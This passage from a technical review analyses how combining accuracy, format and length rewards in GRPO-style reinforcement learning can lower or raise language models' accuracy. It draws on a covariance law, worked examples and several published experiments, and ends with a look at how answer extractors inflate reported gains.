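where $\eta$ is the step size. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For small $\eta$, this is approximately

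$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big],$$

with $\bar s$ the average score. An answer gains probability if its score is above average and loses it otherwise. Multiplying both sides by any one of the rewards, $r_m(y)$, and adding up over all answers gives the change in that reward's average:

$$\Delta \bar r_m = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) + O(\eta^2).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with a high $r_m$ tend to have a high combined score, and negative if they tend to have a low one. With many questions, the covariance in the law is the average of the covariances within each question.

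Biologists have long used the same relation, which they call the Price equation. As *The Price equation program* (2018) sets it out, natural selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness. In training, the answers are the population and the combined score is their fitness.

Putting the combined score itself in place of $r_m$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(s, s)$, which is the variance of $s$ and cannot be negative. So a small enough step of this kind always raises the total, as long as the answers differ in score. The individual rewards have no such guarantee. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into

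$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

The first term is the reward's own contribution, and it is never negative. Accuracy can therefore fall only if correct answers do worse on the other rewards, by enough to outweigh that term. When accuracy is scored 0 or 1 and a share $P$ of the answers is correct, the whole expression reduces to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{accuracy}, s) = P(1-P)\,\big(\bar s_{\text{correct}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

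A trainer can check the sign by logging the average total of correct and of wrong rollouts for each question.

The sign can change during a run even if the reward weights stay fixed, because every covariance depends on the current policy's outputs. Suppose a run rewards short answers. At first, many long answers hit the token limit before they reach a result, so shorter answers are more often correct. Once nearly all answers finish in time, shortening them further means leaving out working, which may lower accuracy.

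When every rollout follows the required format, the format reward has no variance, so its covariance with accuracy in the formula is zero. If accuracy keeps falling after that point, the format reward cannot be the cause through this mechanism.

GRPO departs from the idealised update in two ways. First, it divides each group's deviations by their standard deviation, which cannot change the sign within a question but changes how much each question counts in the average. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that the corresponding variance is a sum of covariances between the rewards. Second, GRPO uses clipping, which removes some terms from the update. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves to first order if the removed part is small compared with how much the objective would have improved without clipping.

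### Two answers, then a third

Suppose accuracy has weight 0.4 and format 0.6, and the model gives only two answers to a question: a correct but untagged one, which has probability 0.7 and scores 0.4, and a wrong but tagged one, which has probability 0.3 and scores 0.6. The covariance between accuracy and the score is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.042$. With a step size of 1, the law therefore predicts that accuracy will fall by 4.2 percentage points in the first step, close to the exact drop of 4.4.

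Each update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.2}$, which adds 0.2 to the log-odds. Ten updates raise the log-odds from −0.85 to 1.15, which lowers accuracy from 70% to 24%.

We can add a third answer that is both correct and tagged. It scores 1.0 but starts with a probability of only 0.001, which we subtract from the probability of the correct untagged answer.

| Updates | Accuracy, two answers | Total reward | Accuracy, three answers | Total reward |
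|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.46 | 70% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 46% | 0.51 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.55 | 33% | 0.61 |
| 15 | 10% | 0.58 | 59% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.59 | 91% | 0.96 |

The wrong answer is initially 300 times as likely as the new one, a difference of 5.7 in log-odds. The new answer scores 0.4 more, so it gains 0.4 in log-odds per update and becomes equally likely after about 14 updates. Accuracy is lowest near the tenth update, where the covariance turns positive, and then recovers. The total reward rises throughout in both cases, so the reward curve alone wouldn't show that accuracy had halved.

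The recovery depends on exact updates, which account for every possible answer. A group of eight rollouts contains the third answer only 0.8% of the time, and the chance of sampling it at least once in 14 groups is about 11%. Until it is sampled, it becomes less likely relative to the wrong tagged answer. If each answer has a separate logit, an unsampled answer's logit doesn't change, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, while the wrong tagged answer's logit rises.

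The exact update is also more favourable to rare answers than an ordinary gradient step. It behaves like a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the distribution rather than in the parameters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that natural-gradient training follows the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, and describes ordinary softmax training as a "warped" version of it. Ordinary training puts rare answers at the disadvantage described earlier. At the start of the example, it would raise the wrong answer's logit nearly 80 times as fast as that of the correct, tagged answer.

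GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. When a group contains only the first two answers, this removes the size of the gap between their rewards, so weights of 0.49 for accuracy and 0.51 for format give exactly the same advantages as weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A slight preference for format then pushes accuracy down as hard as a strong one.

### How often does accuracy fall?

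Lu and Jiang trained three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base) on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They used three rewards, each 0 or 1. The accuracy reward checks the last boxed answer. The clarity reward, which is close to a format reward, requires a non-empty answer box and visible steps, such as two numbered items or two words like "first" and "then". The conciseness reward goes to responses shorter than the running average of all training rollouts so far, so the threshold drops as the responses shrink.

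Each model was trained with ten different reward weightings. A run showed interference on an objective if that objective fell from its peak by more than its usual step-to-step noise and by more than 15% of the range it had covered, and another objective improved after that peak. Accuracy showed interference in 20 of the 30 GRPO runs, 19 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base mostly improved on all three objectives.

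Those 20 runs consisted of all ten on the Qwen2.5 base model, nine of the ten on the instruction-tuned model and one of the ten on Qwen3. In one of the base-model runs, however, the model never learned the task. The models differed in the same way when trained with REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient without clipping.

The count is a rough measure. Lu and Jiang set the 15% threshold within a gap they had seen in their own results, and because the threshold is relative, a run that barely changes can pass it. One REINFORCE run on the instruction-tuned model qualified with a fall of only 4 points. The other falls on that model were substantial. Accuracy started at 48%, rose to between 53% and 58%, then fell to between 38% and 46% by the end, while responses shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340.

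When accuracy falls as another objective improves, the fall may still have a different cause. Han and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, described earlier, lost accuracy late in a run that rewarded only correctness. Lu and Jiang's comparison of separate and combined rewards is therefore better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each of three rewards separately and on all three together, for 315 REINFORCE updates. Before training, the model had 2% accuracy and wrote 989 tokens per response, close to the limit of 1,024.

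| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 5.9 points | 89.3% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 34.9 points | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0% | 15.3 points | 0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 14.1 points | 99.2% | 113 |

The published averages are consistent with three seeds per setting and a test of about 100 questions. The standard deviation of final accuracy across seeds was 1.7 points with the accuracy reward alone and 5.0 points with all three rewards, so the 17.6-point difference between the two settings is much larger than the variation between runs.

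Accuracy also peaked lower with all three rewards, at about 50%, compared with 59% with the accuracy reward alone. The highest of several dozen noisy measurements is partly luck, so accuracy would appear to fall from its peak even if the underlying curve were level. The run with the accuracy reward alone gives an idea of how large this effect is. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points, less than half the fall with all three rewards.

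Conciseness looks like the main source of the conflict. Training for accuracy alone raised clarity from 3% to 89%, so those two objectives are compatible at first. Adding rewards for clarity and conciseness cut the final length from 505 tokens to 113, which leaves much less room to work through a problem. But rewarding clarity can also hurt accuracy. The model trained only for clarity first reached 48% accuracy, apparently because it learned to finish with a boxed answer, which let the checker credit problems it could already solve. It then lost most of that accuracy as its responses grew to the token limit. A run with accuracy and clarity rewards but no conciseness reward would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to clarity and how much to conciseness.

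### Other tasks and larger models

The same rewards don't always conflict. On GSM8K's easier word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 8% accuracy to a peak of 90% and finished at 84.8%, with perfect clarity. The fall from the peak is too small to count as interference. A short response is probably enough for most of these problems.

On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned model to pass tests and be concise. The share of programs passing their tests never rose above its starting value of 56.5% and ended at 42.4%. On XSum, where the model summarises a news article in one sentence, they rewarded conciseness, coverage (the share of the reference summary's words that appear in the model's summary in the same order) and faithfulness (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference summary in the same order). Faithfulness rose from 0.16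 to 0.79, while coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

The XSum result follows almost directly from the scoring. By the end, the summaries were about four tokens long, and a few safe words can match the reference almost perfectly while leaving out nearly all of its content. The result is a clear case of interference, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could be both faithful and complete under better measures. The MBPP decline is harder to dismiss because a concise program can be correct. Both results seem to come from single runs.

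Lu and Jiang trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MATH-500 or on algebra problems from the larger MATH collection and found the same division between model families.

| Model | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 67% to 51% | Early peak to end |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 50% to 38% | Start to end |
| Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | 74% to 51% | Start to end |
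| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 23% to 19% | Slight dip from a low start |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 31% to 80% | Start to end |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, algebra | 49% to 95% | Start to end |

All the models except Qwen3 ended with responses of about 100 tokens. Qwen3's responses also shortened, from about 1,900 tokens to 650, but remained long enough for substantial working. Interference is therefore not limited to small models, and Qwen3-1.7B shows that not every small model has it.

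Results for 7-billion-parameter models can vary widely between runs. With fixed equal weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's accuracy peaked at 66% in every run, but after 210 updates it averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 17 points, again over what appear to be three seeds. A single run could therefore show anything from a moderate decline to a near-total collapse.

### What the sign of the covariance fails to predict

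The size of the covariance tracks progress quite well. On GSM8K, the covariance between accuracy and the weight that the update gave each rollout averaged 0.057 during the first 35 updates, when accuracy was rising quickly, and 0.009 on the plateau afterwards. The covariance for faithfulness on XSum showed a similar pattern.

The sign of the covariance is much less reliable. On MBPP, the covariance for passing tests averaged 0.008 and was never negative at any step, yet the pass rate fell by 14 points. The covariance for coverage on XSum also had a positive average and was negative on only about 2% of steps. A reward may also rise despite a negative covariance. When Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned model on safety prompts, a reward for longer, supposedly more helpful responses rose from 0.39 to 0.72, although its average covariance was slightly negative. But that average includes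 a period when the reward had plateaued, so the covariance may have been positive while the reward was rising.

Even the central MATH-500 result doesn't fit a simple reading of the law. To test a method that adjusts the weights, Lu and Jiang tracked a smoothed covariance for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, well above zero, but accuracy still fell by about 15 points in those runs.

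One possible reason is that the covariance comes from training problems, while the accuracy figures come from test problems. With 32 prompts per update, 315 updates cover a set of 500 problems at least 20 times. The model could learn to produce the right answers to familiar problems with very little working, which would raise training accuracy and keep the covariance positive while accuracy on new problems declined. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, which makes memorising harder, and accuracy held up there. But its problems are also easier, so this is weak evidence. Plotting training and test accuracy together would show whether memorising is the cause.

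Shared parameters are another possible reason. The law treats the answers to each question as separately adjustable, but in a real model, an update that favours a short correct answer to one question may shorten the answers to all the others, including those that need more working. The covariance within each question doesn't capture this spillover, even when it is positive for every question. Large steps add another error because the law leaves out terms in $\eta^2$.

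Comparing gradients doesn't reveal the conflict either. In other kinds of multi-task training, researchers often measure the angle between the gradients of separate objectives and treat an angle above 90 degrees as a conflict. Lu and Jiang found that the cosine of this angle was mostly zero or positive on all three small models, including those whose accuracy was falling, and drifted towards zero during training.

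The covariance law describes one way accuracy can fall while the total reward rises. This mechanism is certainly the cause in the two-answer example, but the measurements don't establish that it is the main cause in the Qwen2.5 runs.

### Why are some models spared?

The law applies to a single update, and gives no reason why Qwen3 should improve on everything while Qwen2.5 loses accuracy under the same rewards. For that, Lu and Jiang turn to the overall shape of the expected total $V(\theta)$ as a function of the parameters. They use the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition,

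$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(V^* - V(\theta)\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\mu$ is a positive constant. If training is a climb up a hill, the condition requires steep ground wherever the climber is far below the summit. There is no ledge or lower peak on which to stop. The constant $\mu$ sets how steep the ground must be.

When the condition holds and the step size is suitable, each update closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and that fraction is proportional to $\mu$. The gap halves in 69 updates if each closes 1% of it, but halving takes about 690,000 updates if each closes one millionth, which in practice looks the same as being stuck.

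The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition dates from 1963, and a 2016 paper made it popular in machine learning. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) list several criticisms of it: it is hard to verify, its constant can be arbitrarily small, and it cannot hold everywhere for standard neural-network training, because such networks have stationary points that are not global optima. Versions that hold only in a region around the current parameters are more plausible. Karimi and colleagues also note that the sum of two functions that satisfy the condition need not satisfy it. Accuracy and format rewards could therefore each be easy to optimise alone while their weighted sum is hard to optimise.

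In the simple case with one question and a separate logit for each answer, Mei and colleagues prove a related inequality:

$$\|\nabla V\| \ge \pi(a^*)\,\big(V^* - V\big),$$

where $\pi(a^*)$ is the current probability of the best answer. The slope can thus be tiny when the best answer is rare. They show that no version of the inequality with a fixed constant is possible. Take three answers worth 5, 4 and 4, and give the best one a probability of 0.1%. The policy is then almost a full point below the optimum, but the gradient has a length of only about 0.001.

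Lu and Jiang try to extend this kind of result to language models. Their theorem gives

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\, s^*\gamma - 2B\,\sigma_{\max}\right).$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability of the best complete response, $s^*$ is its score and $B$ is an upper limit on the size of any score. The quantity $\gamma$ grows when the gradients from different tokens reinforce each other, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. On this account, a model escapes interference if it already gives good responses a fair probability, those responses clearly outscore the rest, and its token gradients don't cancel out.

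The theorem's assumptions are very strong. It requires a single best response that beats every other by a margin. This fails in Lu and Jiang's own experiments, where each of the three rewards is 0 or 1 and many differently worded responses earn the maximum. The theorem also requires that the gradients from all tokens in a response point in broadly similar directions, and that no token's probability exceed $1-\varepsilon$ while the policy is suboptimal.

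The limit on token probabilities also keeps the positive term smaller than the negative term. If a response has 100 tokens and none has a probability above 99%, the whole response has a probability of at most $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is at most 0.58. With the most favourable values for everything else, $\gamma$ is $0.1\,\sigma_{\max}$ and the positive term is about $0.06\,B\sigma_{\max}$. The negative term is $2B\sigma_{\max}$, more than thirty times as large. Allowing higher token probabilities doesn't help, because $\gamma$ shrinks as fast as the odds grow. For a response of $L$ tokens, the positive term is at most roughly $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{L}$.

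So under the theorem's own assumptions, $\mu$ is negative for every suboptimal policy. The inequality then holds only because a squared length is always greater than a negative number, and it guarantees no progress. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that $\mu$ can become negative when the best response is rare, and they regard the theorem mainly as a framework for explanation because its quantities require too much computation for current models. They also tried to align the token gradients during training, but did not get the gains they had hoped for.

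Lu and Jiang point out that interference could occur even with a large positive $\mu$. Such a $\mu$ would ensure that the total approaches its maximum, but accuracy could still fall along the way. In the three-answer example, the total rises at every update and ends near its maximum, but accuracy drops from 70% to 33% before it recovers.

The simplest part of the explanation is still plausible, namely that a model is better protected if it already produces some responses that earn every reward. Qwen3 may do this more often than Qwen2.5. One could test this before training by sampling both models on the same problems and counting the responses that are correct, clear and short.

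## Does a format reward cost accuracy or help it?

Lu and Jiang combined three rewards, so the format reward's effect on accuracy is hard to isolate. Other researchers have trained the same model with and without a format reward, and the effect on accuracy ranges from a large gain to near-total collapse. A format reward tends to help when the checker can read only answers in the required layout. It tends to hurt when the model can earn it more easily by skipping the work, or when a wrong answer in the right layout scores higher than a correct one in the wrong layout.

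### One model, three rewards

In a small experiment posted online in 2026, the experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems, using eight rollouts per problem and at most 512 tokens per response. The experimenter prompted the model to work step by step and put its final answer between answer tags. One run rewarded only the tags. A second rewarded only accuracy and counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the text. A third weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. In all three runs, the experimenter measured accuracy by taking the last number in each response as the model's answer.

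| Reward | Format compliance, start to step 100 | Accuracy, start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% to 100% | 22.8% to 2.5% |
| Accuracy only | 39.0% to 6.2% | 25.8% to 33.5% |
| Accuracy 0.7, format 0.3 | 39.0% to 83.8% | 25.8% to 32.5% |

The experimenter wrongly predicted that the unrewarded measure would stay level in the first two runs and that the easy format reward would crowd out accuracy in the third.

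In the format-only run, most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy fell to 6% and format compliance rose to 97%. The experimenter argues that nothing protects accuracy once every response earns the format reward. That explains why accuracy didn't recover, but not the initial drop, which happened while the format reward still varied between rollouts. By the covariance law, tagged responses were probably correct less often than untagged ones during those steps. Perhaps the model learned to write the tags early and leave out the working. Response lengths would help to check this.

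In the accuracy-only run, the model got no reward for writing the tags and mostly stopped using them. But training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the same reward raised compliance from 23.0% to 39.8%. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model could earn the accuracy reward only for a correct answer inside the tags, compliance rose from 41.7% to 89.0% without a separate format reward.

All of these runs used a single seed, and the evaluation set had only 50 problems. The published figures are consistent with eight sampled responses per problem, or 400 in total. With 400 responses, sampling noise alone gives the difference between two accuracy scores a standard error of up to about 3 points. The same untrained model scored 22.8% in one run and 25.8% in the other two, which the experimenter attributes to different hardware.

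The fall to 2.5% and the large changes in compliance are too big to be sampling noise. The mixed run's accuracy gain of 6.7 points is less certain, because it was only 2.2 points at step 80, and accuracy in the accuracy-only run dropped by 6.2 points between steps 20 and 40. The experiment shows that a format reward can severely reduce accuracy when used alone, and that adding it to an accuracy reward doesn't necessarily do so, but it can't show how often either happens.

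It also doesn't show that the mixed reward works as well as the accuracy reward alone. The accuracy-only run reached 49.8% on the lenient measure, the one used as the training reward, while the mixed run's total reward of 0.570 implies about 45.5% on the same measure.

### When the penalty falls on correct answers

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format reward. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a rule that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

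Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its written reasoning became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the rule penalizes correct exploration, because many base models can't follow the format well at first and some of the penalized responses contain correct answers. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one correct answer without a box, one wrong answer in a box, and six wrong answers without boxes. With the standard reward, only the correct response gets a positive advantage. Under the strict rule, only the boxed wrong answer gets one, because it alone avoids the penalty, and the update makes the correct response less likely, along with the six unboxed wrong ones.

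The harm comes from ranking a correct answer without a box below a wrong answer with one. The 0.7/0.3 mixture in the previous experiment avoids this ranking, since a correct untagged response earns 0.7 and a wrong tagged one earns 0.3. The minus sign itself does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Adding 1 to every reward therefore changes nothing, and a penalty of −1 for a missing box is equivalent to a bonus of 1 for having one.

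This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B already uses the box, so the penalty affects few of its correct answers, and something else must explain its late decline. The comparison is also based on training curves, apparently from one run per setting, so chance may account for part of the difference.

All ten models improved without the format reward. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, rose from 15.8% to 34.4% on MATH-500. The same base model stalled in Han and colleagues' experiment, which required each response to end with a particular line. Zeng and colleagues also used easier problems and gave their weaker models a simpler prompt, so the looser format rule may not explain the difference. But their result does show that a base model with half a billion parameters can learn from this kind of training.

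### Format and length instead of correct answers

A format reward can also raise accuracy when training uses no correct answers at all. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, compared three rewards, mainly on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first was the usual 1 for a correct answer. The second paid 1 if a program could read the model's answer as valid mathematics, whether or not it was right. The third added a reward for length:

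$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le p,\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p < x \le 1.\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the response's length as a share of the maximum, and $p$ is the preferred share, normally 0.5. The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response can't score above 0 in total, whatever its length.

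During the first 15 steps, the model trained only on format improved about as fast as the one trained on correct answers. Those steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model then levelled off and had barely improved further after 100 steps. This is to be expected, because a format reward gives well-formatted answers the same score whether they are right or wrong.

The table gives the average accuracy on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, after training on 17,000 problems.

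| Base model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

On the two Qwen models, rewarding format alone produced about 90% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The share was 59% on the Llama model and 44% on the Mistral model. Adding the length reward raised these to 85% and 88%. Xin and colleagues report higher percentages because they compare final scores, which include what the model could already do before training.

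The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3.8 points higher when rewarded for format and length than when rewarded for correct answers, but this lead is small. AIME has only 30 problems and counts for a third of the average, so two extra problems there account for 2.2 of the 3.8 points. The order was the same after training on 7,500 MATH problems instead, and on three benchmarks chosen because Qwen was unlikely to have seen them in pretraining. On those benchmarks, the average rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the reward for format only, 16.3% with the reward for correct answers, and 18.8% with the reward for format and length.

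The method depends on what the model can already do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts before training, and between 94.0% and 94.4% after, depending on the reward. All the models in the table had already received extra mathematical training, and Xin and colleagues expect limited gains from a weaker base model.

It also depends on a sensible target length. With a reward that kept rising with length, the token limit cut off 52.9% of responses by step 54 and accuracy suffered. With $p$ set to 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early jump.

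### Why the same kind of reward has opposite effects

Training on format alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy but nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's. One difference is how the two experiments scored unformatted responses. Xin and colleagues count an answer as correct only if their program can extract it, so a model that learns to present its final answer in an extractable form gets credit for more of the problems it can solve. In a test with sampled answers on MATH-500, format-only training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's format compliance from 87.3% to 96.3% and its accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. The GSM8K experiment with the 0.5B model took the last number in the response as the answer, so adding tags did little to make answers easier to extract.

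The starting compliance rate also differed. At 87.3% compliance, about 66% of groups of eight contain both compliant and noncompliant responses, and at 96.3% only 26% do, so the format reward stops affecting training before it has changed the model very much. Starting from 43.8%, the model has much further to go before that happens.

Longer training might also have changed the result. Lu and Jiang's clarity-only model lost most of its early gain in accuracy, so a format-only model that looks stable at step 100 could still decline.

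In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded any response that contained a non-empty answer box. This format reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 13.8 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The gain from the format reward was still there after 300 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters also improved clearly with the format reward. On Llama and OLMo models, rewards that ignored correctness mostly had little effect or lowered accuracy.

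This seems to conflict with the Llama result in the table above, where format alone added 11.7 points. The models' earlier training could explain the gap, since OctoThinker is a Llama model with additional mathematical training and Shao and colleagues used the ordinary versions. The different format rules could also explain it.

### When the two rewards help, compete or leave each other alone

The format and accuracy rewards support each other most directly when the checker needs the format to find the answer. A response can then earn the accuracy reward only if it has the right format, so the accuracy reward also trains the model to use that format. This may explain why the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that models with well-designed prompts can quickly learn the format from an accuracy reward alone. A separate format reward is then most useful early in training, when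 the model sometimes uses the right format but rarely gives a correct answer in it.

A format reward can also keep answers readable later in training. In *ATLAS* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, removing the format reward made final answers harder to extract and lowered the score on the BLINK benchmark by 1.3 points, from 51.3. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a larger failure. When Qwen3-4B was trained on hard mathematics with a correctness-only reward, more than half of its responses had an invalid format, compared with under 20% for most other reward schemes. Its accuracy also dropped abnormally. The suggested cause is that responses hit the length limit, in which case the invalid format may be a symptom of the problem.

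If the model already follows the format almost every time, the format reward hardly varies and barely interacts with the accuracy reward. In *STVG-R1* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and video, already wrote the required tags, and training it to locate objects in video went almost identically with and without the format reward.

The strictness of the format rule also matters, especially if obeying it changes how the model reasons. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *PrAg-PO* that simple rewards for each correct tag usually worked best. One stricter rule required a boxed answer followed by fewer than 70 characters, to stop the model from rambling after answering. That rule could cause an early collapse and much lower accuracy.

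Format rewards clearly helped in one case from the same work. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 prompt templates that asked for different layouts, such as free-form working, tagged reasoning or a separate section for checking the answer. Where a template required particular tags or phrases, the model earned a format reward for using them. Without these rewards, the model largely ignored the templates and wrote everything in the same free-form style. Its accuracy was consistently lower, and training collapsed at around 1,500 steps. With the rewards, the model kept improving past 2,000 steps. The benefit probably came from variety among the rollouts, so the result doesn't imply that rewarding one fixed layout would help in the same way.

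A format rule can also protect a behaviour that the accuracy reward does not measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped reasoning consistently in the requested language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for language consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the format reward kept a model from skipping its reasoning when it graded other models' answers. With this reward, agreement with the reference judgements rose from 42.9% to 49.7% on the JudgeBench benchmark but fell from 63.4% to 60.7% on the RMB benchmark.

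The most careful of these tests comes from Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using three rewards with three seeds each. The first reward gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. The second gave partial credit for overlapping words. The third was the same as the second, except that a well-formatted answer with no overlapping words scored 0.1 instead of 0. This format reward never adds to the score of a partly correct answer, and it is a tenth of the score for a fully correct one.

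The table shows exact-match accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks, using each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Partial credit | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Partial credit and 0.1 for format | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

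The format reward had no clear effect on accuracy, which rose by 0.9 points on two seeds and fell by 1.0 on the third. On questions that required several linked facts, it did reduce the share of responses that ended without an answer, from 12.7% under partial credit alone to 5.0%. For seed 42, the share of valid answers across all benchmarks rose by 8.9 points but accuracy rose by only 0.9, which suggests that most of the additional answers were wrong.

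Partial credit for the content made a larger difference, and exact match scored lowest on every seed. Jayadas and colleagues chose the checkpoints using the same benchmarks they report, which inflates all the scores and may favour some rewards over others. They also trained only one model. *PrAg-PO*'s ablation and *STVG-R1* used Qwen models too, so most of the evidence here on Llama, OLMo and Mistral comes from the 2025 experiments.

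## How much of a reported accuracy gain is only a change of format?

An accuracy score depends on the model's answers and on the program that reads them. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, split the score into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times u,$$

where $q$ is the share of responses in which the answer extractor finds an answer, and $u$ is the share of those answers that are correct. If the extractor finds an answer in half of the responses and 80% of those answers are correct, the model scores 40%. If training raises $q$ to 95% and leaves $u$ alone, the score rises to 76%, although the model may be solving exactly the same problems as before.

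The experimenter who trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with three different rewards also measured how much the extractor affects measured accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger language model, picked out the final answer in 500 of the small model's GSM8K responses. It agreed with the experimenter's own labels on 48 of 50 responses. Based on these answers, 140 of the 500 responses (28%) were correct. The table shows the results of three simple extractors on the same responses.

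| What the extractor accepts | Correct responses credited | Wrong responses credited | Accuracy reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last number in the response | 128 of 140 | 5 | 26.6% | 0.938 |
| The right number anywhere | 135 of 140 | 57 | 38.4% | 0.813 |
| The number between the answer tags | 44 of 140 | 2 | 9.2% | 0.473 |

F1 combines precision, the share of credited responses that are correct, with recall, the share of correct responses that are credited. The tag extractor has a low F1 because it misses two thirds of the correct responses.

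When the experimenter used the tag extractor as the reward, accuracy measured by that extractor rose from 10.0% to 27.0%. Accuracy measured by the last number in the response rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to write the tags.

The last-number extractor was the most faithful of the three, but it gave the worst result as a reward. On 50 test problems with greedy decoding, the untrained model scored 46%. It scored 48% after training with the tag extractor, 46% with the anywhere extractor and 32% with the last-number extractor. The 14-point drop is only seven problems, the standard error of such a difference is up to about 10 points, and each reward had only one training run. With sampled answers, though, the model trained with the last-number extractor improved from 26.5% to 32.5%. This is weak evidence that a faithful extractor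 makes a bad reward, but the best extractor for measuring accuracy may not be the best one to train on.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect on models that other researchers had already trained and released. Lyu generated answers from a base model and from its successor trained with reinforcement learning, then scored the stored answers twice. The first score came from an extractor copied from public code, and the improvement it shows is the reported gain. The second came from one fixed extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or stated in the text, for example after "the answer is". The difference is the format gain:

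$$\text{format gain} = \text{reported gain} - \text{gain under the fixed extractor}.$$

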